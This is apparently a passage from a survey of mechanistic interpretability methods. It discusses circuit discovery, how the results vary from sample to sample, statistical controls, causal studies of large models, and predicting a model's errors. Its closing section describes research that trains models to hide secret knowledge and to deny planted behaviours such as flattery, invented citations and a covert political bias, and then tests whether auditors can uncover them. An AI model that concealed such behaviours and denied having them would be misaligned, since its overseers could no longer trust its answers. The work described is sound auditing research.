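The 96 is less impressive than it looks, because each case allowed up to 50 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of reversing a ranking, the search would succeed in 92% of cases. Restoring 80% of the groups also brings both circuits close to the full model, so their ranking at that size may be weak evidence about the circuits. To judge the result, we would need to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking. The 60 cases with small restorations are better evidence, because most of the original intervention was still in place.

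### Activations that no ordinary run produces

Context distortion is one case of a wider problem. An intervention can put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour in that state may not be evidence of how it normally works.

Zeros and random noise are the most obvious causes of abnormal activations. Averages and activations from other inputs usually stay closer to normal, as Miller and colleagues note, but they can also create states the model would not normally reach. If a model arranges the days of the week on a circle, the average over all seven lies at the centre, which represents no day. And when a researcher patches in activations from another input for half of the components, each activation is normal on its own, but the combination may be one that no text produces.

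An unusual state created by patching is harmless if the unusual part lies along directions that don't affect any later component, since it then doesn't change the output. It is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't, as in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. A researcher can't tell from the output alone which of these has happened. Comparing the patched activations with a large sample of ordinary ones would identify unusual states, but it wouldn't show whether they are harmful.

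### Components that compensate

Backup components can also hide the effect of an intervention by making up for what it removes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-repair among attention heads the *Hydra effect*.

A researcher can get around self-repair by ablating the backup components together with the main one. But ablating more components increases context distortion, because the remaining components receive inputs further from their normal ones.

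Redundancy also makes the result of a search arbitrary. Suppose that heads A and B can each supply the answer alone. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks how much each removal changes the model's output. If it tests A first, it removes A, because B still supplies the answer, and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A. If the heads are less evenly matched, a small difference in the data can determine which one it keeps. The two possible circuits contain different heads but behave alike, and neither shows that the model has both heads.

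### Different circuits for the same task

Makou and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In their main task, the model has to copy from an earlier sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" it should output D. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the Pythia models' training data, from fairly rare to very common, and added a mixed control set. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on each of five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

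They measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, but two circuits for the same band, from different samples of words, overlapped by only 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

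Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences had any function. They took the connections that all five conditions shared, added those found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on that band. A mechanism specific to rare words should have helped much less with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly.

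To show that the test behind this negative result can also come out positive, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after the other it had to recall a memorised pair. In six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect two cleanly separate mechanisms in a tiny model, but it might miss two that share most of their parts.

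"One mechanism" is also a little too strong for the copying task. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits for the more common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. That is plausible, but it would still mean the circuits are not fully interchangeable. On a second task, matching verbs to subjects, connections specific to one band again helped the other bands nearly as much as their own, but the circuits no longer differed in size.

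Their study also shows that a circuit's score depends heavily on which connections count as part of it. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, even those the method rejected. Doing so raised the accuracy of the fully shared core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, compared with keeping only the selected connections. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite for GPT-2, with a higher score for single connections. No fixed correction can therefore convert one kind of score into the other.

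### Stable circuits that fit every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit is *consistent*, meaning that the same parts recur across examples, and whether it is *specific* to its task. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they took the top 10% of the model's parts by estimated importance. The task's circuit is the set of parts in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

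They did this for whole components and for single neurons, using integrated gradients and RelP. The table gives the results in that order.

| Parts of the circuit | Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 89%, 78% | 0.7, 5.4 points |
| Single neurons in MLPs | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 points |

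Circuits of whole components are consistent but hardly specific. With integrated gradients, removing the circuit for logic damages addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition does. In some models, this result was almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a circuit made of the top 10% has 23. With integrated gradients, the task circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLPs, and each model has only 26 MLPs. Two circuits that each contain most of these MLPs must overlap, whatever the tasks are.

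The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. Circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Overlap between the circuits for two tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model solves them in the same way.

Both studies find that a circuit's structure is a poor guide to its function. Makou and colleagues found that different circuits can do the same task, while Li and Subramani found similar circuits for unrelated tasks. The studies differ on what instability means. Li and Subramani found that neurons rarely recur across examples, and they take this as a sign that a neuron circuit doesn't describe the task as a whole. But if many neurons are interchangeable, the neurons could change from example to example while the computation stayed the same.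 Testing the neurons selected for one example on another, as Makou and colleagues did with connections, would help show which interpretation is right.

### Importance scores that depend on the sample

Some instability arises before any method chooses a circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of patching every connection in GPT-2 small, one input at a time, on the task about John and Mary. The effect of a connection varied widely between inputs of the same kind, and estimating it with EAP or its variants added further noise.

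A method then averages these effects and keeps the connections above some cutoff, so small fluctuations in the averages can produce different circuits. Suppose a connection's true average effect is 0.02, its effect varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the method uses a sample of 100 inputs. The estimated average then has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$. With a cutoff of 0.03, the method will select the connection in about 16% of samples. Many of a model's thousands of connections lie near the cutoff.

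Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They also paraphrased the prompts, changed the replacement activations, and varied the settings of the methods. In GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, nearly every source of variation produced very different circuits. They recommend that researchers always resample the data in this way and report how much the circuits overlap. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that most runs select. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their study, but neither this method nor resampling helps with an error that every run repeats.

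### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, some regions of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a language model. It runs a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing, on 300 film reviews. Some directions in the model's activations correlate significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether a review is positive, and a simple probe predicts this better than chance.

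A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but the probe is harder to dismiss because its success may be real. Even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can detect that a review contains "awful". The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

The remedy is to compare a score with what the same method achieves on a network that lacks the mechanism. The comparison network can differ from the real one in several ways, each suited to a different question:

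- Fully random weights show how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture.
- Random weights in a single block show whether that block matters.
- A checkpoint from early in training shows whether the result depends on what the model learned later.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a formal test of this kind removes some false discoveries made with probes and makes the remaining effects much smaller. The paper also rightly calls this a low bar. A parasite feature exploits directions that the model has learned, so it can exist only in a trained model, and an explanation based on one could easily score higher than a random network. A stricter control is to test false hypotheses about the same trained model, like the carry that changes a sum by 7.

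### Bounds that hold while the test goes on

Suppose a researcher watches the score as the trials come in and stops once it looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't valid in this case, because it allows a 5% chance of error at every look, and these chances add up. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts statistical methods that avoid this problem. The procedure has four steps:

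1. Specify which inputs and interventions the claim covers, how often each should occur, and a score between 0 and 1. The claim concerns the average score $\theta$ over this whole population.
2. Draw an input and an intervention at random, run the network, and record the score.
3. Compute an interval for $\theta$ from all trials so far.
4. Stop when the lower end of the interval is above the target, such as 90%, or when the budget runs out.

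In the simplest version, the interval after $n$ trials is the average score plus or minus

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

$\delta$ is the total chance of error, for example 5%, and $\delta_n$ is the part assigned to look number $n$. Since $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the parts add up to $\delta$. The chance that any interval misses $\theta$ is therefore at most $\delta$, no matter when the researcher stops.

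A second version needs far fewer trials. For every possible value $m$ of the average, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that $m$ is wrong. Each score $Y$ multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + \lambda(Y - m)$, and the gambler must choose $\lambda$ before seeing $Y$. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. We can therefore rule out every $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars.

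For example, suppose that $m = 0.9$ and that the network and the explanation agree on every trial, so $Y$ is always 1. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, $\lambda = 0.5$, the money grows by 5% per trial and passes 20 dollars after 62 trials. In the experiments, the fastest certification of 90% took 64 trials, compared with 1,141 for the simple version.

A researcher can also test more of the interventions where the explanation seems likely to fail, as long as the results are weighted to correct for the oversampling. If one kind of intervention occurs five times as often in the test as in the population the claim covers, each of its results counts for a fifth. The researcher must always draw some interventions from the original population to keep the weights from growing too large. In one experiment, targeted sampling roughly doubled the number of trials needed to certify a good explanation,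 so Asiaee recommends it mainly for finding failures.

### What the certificate covers

The guarantee holds only for the interventions named in the first step. Asiaee compressed a small network that recognises handwritten digits by removing half the units in one layer, then swapped units between inputs in both versions. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time. At a 50% chance, it agreed 69% of the time, and Asiaee could not certify any compressed network at 90%.

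In a second experiment, Asiaee certified circuits in GPT-2 small on the task about John and Mary. Asiaee copied each circuit's activations from an intact run into a corrupted one and scored the circuit by the share of the model's preference for the right name that this restored. A circuit of 13 heads restored 97% and needed 102 trials to certify 90%, while a circuit of only three heads restored 96% and needed 110 trials.

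This result doesn't show that three heads explain the behaviour. These heads write the name into the output, and activations copied from the intact run already contain the results of all the earlier steps. The score also treats any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. The certificate is correct in both cases, but the score it certifies doesn't measure whether the circuit is complete.

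Asiaee says that the method estimates a chosen quantity but can't show that the quantity captures the mechanism. With enough trials, the false carry hypotheses that Sutter and colleagues fitted to Llama would also receive a certificate at 90%. A researcher who tests 50 circuits and reports the best one has to divide the 5% chance of error among all 50.

The same method can also bound the difference between two explanations tested on the same inputs and interventions. Asiaee uses this to compare ways of compressing a network. In one comparison the gap was 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of 6.7 points for the simple version and 1.6 for the betting version, so only the betting version could rule out a tie. Researchers could use the method to compare a proposed explanation with a deliberately false one, fitting both with the same kind of alignment map. A lower bound on that gap would be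 more informative than a lower bound on the proposed explanation's score alone.

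## Causal studies of large models

Most of the experiments on the scores themselves used GPT-2 small or models not much larger. Researchers have run causal tests on models up to 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, and the kind of evidence they accept has changed. In 2023, they tested whether an explanation predicted a model's answers across a set of questions. By 2025, they were testing whether changing one part of a commercial model moved other parts in the expected direction on a single prompt.

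### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering school and professional subjects. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26% of the time, which is close to guessing, but scored 32% when judged on the text of the answers. The largest version picked the right letter 68% of the time. Matching an answer to its letter therefore seemed to be a separate skill that only the largest version had, and the researchers tried to explain that skill alone.

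Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, so it has 5,200 components. Patching them one at a time would take 5,200 runs for every pair of prompts. Lieberum and colleagues used a shortcut. The final residual stream is the sum of all the components' outputs, so if we hold its overall scale fixed, one run shows how much each component adds directly to the score of each token:

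$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\, W_U f(p)$$

Here $f(p)$ is the component's output on prompt $p$, RMS is the scale of the final vector, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns vectors into token scores. They subtracted the average over A, B, C and D, so a component counted only if it favoured the right letter over the others. Across 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

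When Lieberum and colleagues copied all 45 activations from a question with a different answer, Chinchilla mostly switched to that question's letter. But they had selected these components for writing to the output, so the test locates only the end of the mechanism, as with the three heads that Asiaee certified in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues say that patching in this direction finds a cross-section of the circuit. They also couldn't explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched.

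They then asked what some of these components represent. Several heads attend from the last token to the correct letter and copy it. A head computes where to attend by comparing a *query* vector at the current token with a *key* vector at each earlier token. The researchers could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and they guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item".

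They tested the guess by relabelling the options. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the reduced heads recovered only a third to half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and these heads hardly contributed. The dimensions seem to encode partly an option's place in the list and partly something specific to the usual letters. This is the most informative test in the study, because the second option in an ordinary question is always labelled B, so ordinary questions can't separate the two explanations.

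### A price range in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) wrote four complete explanations, in the form of high-level models, and then looked for them in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. All four high-level models solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not distinguish between them.

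| What the high-level model computes | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range, to compare with the price | 70% | about 60% |
| The range as a single variable | 72% | about 60% |

Suppose the range is 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and the price is 0.50 in the base and 9.50 in the source. The answer to both is "No". If we copy only the result of the lower-bound check from the source into the base, the explanation predicts "Yes", because the price now counts as above the lower bound and still counts as below the upper one. A patch that copied the source's answer would leave "No", so this swap can distinguish the two. However, the average IIA also includes swaps for which copying the answer would be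 enough to produce the predicted output.

The researchers used a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Its rotation has 16.8 million entries and could well have overfit, so they tested it in several ways. A rotation trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars reached 94% IIA on that range and 95% on the range from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars without retraining. When they changed the answers requested in the prompt from "Yes" or "No" to "True" or "False", IIA was 83%. In a network of the same design with random weights, the best rotation scored 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% on these checks.

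These controls make a memorised map unlikely, but they don't rule out parasite features, which can also carry over to new inputs. The comparison between the four hypotheses is uneven, because the two that passed use yes-or-no variables and the two that failed use variables with many values, which are harder to fit. Wu and colleagues accept that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is absent. Their study is good evidence that Alpaca contains directions that act like comparisons with the bounds, and weaker evidence that it doesn't use the midpoint.

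### Circuits in CodeLlama

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) searched for circuits in CodeLlama 13B, which has 3,872,820 connections between components. ACDC tests connections one at a time, so even at one second per test it would need 45 days. *Edge pruning* tests them all together by giving each connection a *mask* between 0 and 1, which sets the share of the original activation that the connection passes on. The rest comes from the activation on a corrupted prompt, much as in the later *Matryoshka Attribution*. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes them towards 0. Finally, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

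On 200 examples in GPT-2 small, edge pruning took 46 minutes and ACDC took more than five hours. EAP took 21 seconds, but its circuit was much less accurate. Its KL divergence from the full model was 3.47, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 0.25 for edge pruning.

Bhaskar and colleagues had CodeLlama evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit for prompts with only instructions and another for prompts with three solved examples.

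| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Connections in both | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The instruction circuit's accuracy is 2.75 points below the full model's, but the two gave different answers to 10% of the questions. If both always answer "True" or "False", only the model was right on about 6.4% of the questions, and only the circuit was right on about 3.6%. These differences partly cancel, so the gap in accuracy is smaller than the rate of disagreement.

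Bhaskar and colleagues conclude from the 653 shared connections that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one connection on average, but exceeding that number is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since Li and Subramani found large overlaps between circuits for unrelated tasks. The circuit for a different task in CodeLlama would be a better comparison. Bhaskar and colleagues also examined only one small region of the circuits and left the rest to future work, so they learned less about what CodeLlama's parts do than the earlier studies learned about Chinchilla and Alpaca.

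### A replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first rebuilt part of the model out of units that are easier to read. They worked at Anthropic and applied the method to its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and to a small research model with 18 layers. It has five steps:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
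2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the *replacement model*.
3. For the prompt under study, add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. This difference is the *error term*. Also fix the attention patterns and the scaling of the vectors at their values in the original run.
4. Draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the weight between them.
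5. Remove the weak nodes and links, and group similar features by hand.

Without the corrections in step 3, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, but its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model's transcoder.

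The error terms make the replacement model's output match the original model's exactly for any transcoder, even one with random features, so the match is not evidence for the graph. That evidence has to come from interventions on the original model.

For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku shows two parallel paths. One computes the last digit from 6 and 9, and the other estimates the size of the sum. Late features combine the two results into 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku's output changed to 98. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 9 changed the output to 91.

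Both results support the claim that the two paths are separate. But the test is easier to pass than the one for the carry hypothesis, which predicts that a swap will turn 91 into exactly 81. The graph predicts that the last digit will change and the tens digit won't, but not what the new last digit will be. The researchers also changed whole groups of features at once, held attention fixed, and usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They call this degree of validation very coarse.

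In broader checks, the graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When the same changes were made in the original model and the corrected replacement, their effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the effects point in the same direction. Even with the best possible scaling, that leaves $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of the squared effect unpredicted. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers, so a long chain in a graph needs more evidence than a single link.

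### What the graphs leave out

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attends where it does. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Haiku answers "(B)". The graph traces this answer to a feature active at the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified that option. Lieberum and colleagues had studied this kind of attention in Chinchilla, so on multiple-choice questions the newer method doesn't explain something that the older one partly explained.

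Error terms can also hide the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the trace did not show where the features that led to the refusal came from.

Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of third-party notes on the work, reports that about 25% of prompts yielded satisfying insight. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where attention was not the crux. The published examples therefore show what the method can do when it works, but not how often a new graph will be right.

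Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are not public. Anthropic released tools for tracing circuits in open models and used them on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### Automatic descriptions of attribution graphs

People still had to group the features and name the groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both steps in *ADAG*, mainly for Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated some analyses on Qwen3 32B. Their graphs use the model's own neurons and need no transcoder. For each neuron, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model describes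 each group. A second language model then tries to predict the contributions from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the measured values.

Arora and colleagues compared a language model's descriptions with a human expert's for eight groups that people had already identified in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. For inputs, the model's descriptions scored 0.77 on average and the expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the scores were 0.81 and 0.65. The comparison favours the language model because they kept the best of its 20 attempts for each group. The score measures how well a description predicts gradient estimates, which may differ from the results of an intervention.

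In their second case, a user in a hurry mentions five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes advises taking all of them. Arora and colleagues set each group of neurons to zero or doubled it, sampled 50 answers each time, and had another model judge them. When they left the neurons unchanged, 28% of the answers were harmful.

| Automatic label | Neurons | Harmful answers, group at zero | Harmful answers, group doubled |
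|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits the result, since removing a "safety redirect" should make harmful answers more common. But removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what the labels suggest. Across about 150 versions of the prompt, harmful answers were less common when "medication safety deflection" contributed more, so its label fits the correlation but conflicts with the intervention. ADAG found groups of neurons that strongly affect the advice, but the labels for two of these five would lead a reader to expect the wrong effect.

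### Where the cost lies

Testing a finished explanation takes fairly little computation even in a large model, although a forward pass in Chinchilla takes about 600 times as much as one in GPT-2 small. A forward pass needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Catching an error on one input in 10,000 requires 30,000 random interventions. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 1,000-token prompts, these take about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, including the source runs. That is less than five hours on one H100, a common AI processor, at the speed that Ameisen and colleagues assume.

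Finding the explanation takes far more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes 210 H100-hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 3,844 for the 9-billion-parameter version. Bhaskar and colleagues needed 32 H100s to run edge pruning on CodeLlama because the method has to keep every component's output in memory separately.

The number of parts also makes the results hard to read. An attribution graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

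Clean pairs of inputs are easy to make for Boolean expressions but hard for most of what people ask a language model. Circuit tracing can work from a single prompt, but it may still need a pair when the explanation is that a feature was *inactive*, because its graph shows only active features. To explain why Haiku answers questions about Michael Jordan but not about an invented "Michael Batkin", Ameisen and colleagues had to compare the two prompts. They expect such pairs to be important in many future analyses.

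Longer answers make testing much slower. If each of the 30,000 interventions required 100 sampled answers of 1,000 tokens, testing would take more than 230 hours instead of five, and longer in practice because models generate text less efficiently than they read it. The studies of Chinchilla, Alpaca and CodeLlama all used one-word or one-letter answers. ADAG's medical case evaluated whole answers but traced the neurons' contributions only to the first token.

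Human labour may be the hardest requirement to reduce. Wu and colleagues could test only the four explanations they had thought of. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features even in addition, where they could check every possible input. Examples of ordinary text led them to think that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded specifically to a 6 and a 9. They also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so a feature labelled "say 'during'" would cover only some of the cases.

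### Models designed to be easier to test

Developers can train a model whose parts are easier to identify, instead of explaining a finished one. Barez and colleagues list *weight-sparse training* as one way to do this. It forces most of the weights to zero during training, so each neuron has few connections and a circuit has fewer parts to check. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 and found small, readable circuits for simple tasks. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and they had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the models in this section have.

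In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, then trained the model to pass its results through a layer of these concepts just before the output. The score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder, so anyone can remove a concept and see its effect.

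On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This gap doesn't show how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data and architecture. Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of compute. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale.

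However, the exact sum covers only the last step. If Steerling-8B answered 91 to 27 + 64, a researcher could see that a concept such as "two-digit number" raised the score of that answer. But the addition would still happen in the ordinary transformer layers below, and to find out whether the model carries the one, the researcher would have to search those layers as in any other model.

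## Validation by prediction and practical use

Even when nobody knows a model's mechanism, researchers can test whether an explanation lets them predict the model's behaviour or do something useful with the model better than they could without the explanation.

### Predicting wrong answers

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of Llama 3 8B's answers to unfamiliar prompts were wrong. They assumed that if the model normally uses a certain variable to solve a task, an answer it produces without using that variable is less likely to be right.

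In one of their tasks, the model sees an example of a city and its country, then names the country of another city. In an unfamiliar version, the prompt gives two examples, both from Suriname, and then asks about a city somewhere else. The model might answer "Suriname" just by repeating the examples. *Counterfactual simulation* is meant to detect such cases:

1. Use distributed alignment search (DAS) on ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, to find the part of the activations that holds the country.
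2. Run the model on the new prompt, and save its answer and the contents of that part.
3. Copy the saved contents into runs on several ordinary prompts.
4. Score the answer by how often the patched runs give the same one.

If the model answered "Suriname" but the saved contents make the patched runs answer "France", the score is low, and the answer is probably wrong.

*Value probing* requires less computation. It trains a classifier to predict the variable's value from the same part of the activations, and uses the classifier's confidence in the most likely value as the score. Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the model's own probability for its answer, and with probes they trained on right and wrong answers.

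They used five tasks, each with two kinds of unfamiliar prompts. The table gives the AUROC for six of these ten settings. AUROC here is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The second column shows the best of four versions of the confidence score.

| Task and change to the prompts | Model's confidence | Probe at the last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
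|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| John, Mary and the drink. Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| A city's country. Examples from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions. A misleading fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Pretending not to know Harry Potter. Longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
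| Pretending not to know Harry Potter. Reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. It helps most when the new prompts are hard for the model. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy on countries fell only from 90% to 89%, and its confidence predicted errors just as well as counterfactual simulation (AUROC 0.93 for both). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC for confidence dropped to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

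Some of this advantage may come from running the model many times rather than from finding the right variable. A fairer test is to train the same kind of probe on the variable and on the rest of the activations. The probe on the variable did better in seven of the ten settings. This supports the explanations but is less impressive than the results in the table.

The near-perfect score on the John and Mary task also calls for some caution. The variable in that task is whether the giver is named first or second, and Huang and colleagues infer its expected value from either the prompt or the model's answer. Anyone who can work out the value from the prompt can also work out the right answer, so they can grade the model without any prediction.

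A good score doesn't rule out a parasite feature either. Suppose an alignment map reads the true carry from a direction that the model doesn't use for addition, and writes it along a direction that changes the answer. When the model fails to carry, the patched runs follow the true carry and so differ from the model's answer. The method would then correctly predict an error, even though it had found a variable that the model doesn't use.

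Predicting errors provides information that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) alone does not. Variables with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this relationship did not hold near 100%. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right. They would prefer the variable that predicts errors better if two candidates had the same IIA.

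They note that DAS finds only variables that lie in a linear subspace, and that it requires a high-level model of the task before the search begins. They argue that partial knowledge of the task is enough, because all multiple-choice questions share a format even when nobody knows how the model solves the abstract algebra ones. Partial knowledge was enough in their experiments, but the gain was small. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence predicted errors slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.81 to 0.79).

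### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can also train a hidden behaviour into a model and check whether investigators find it. They do this to prepare for audits of real models, which may have learned behaviours their developers don't know about.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another followed an instruction encoded in the prompt, and a third gave advice that fitted the user's gender. A smaller language model then acted as the auditor, with one guess at the word, five at the instruction, and one at the gender, where random guessing would be right half the time.

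The techniques that worked best needed no access to the model's activations. In *prefilling*, the auditor's tool supplies the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A related technique has the model write the user's next message. Giving the auditor features from a sparse autoencoder, or the words that a middle layer seemed about to predict, also consistently raised the auditor's success rate, but by less.

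In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger set of models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

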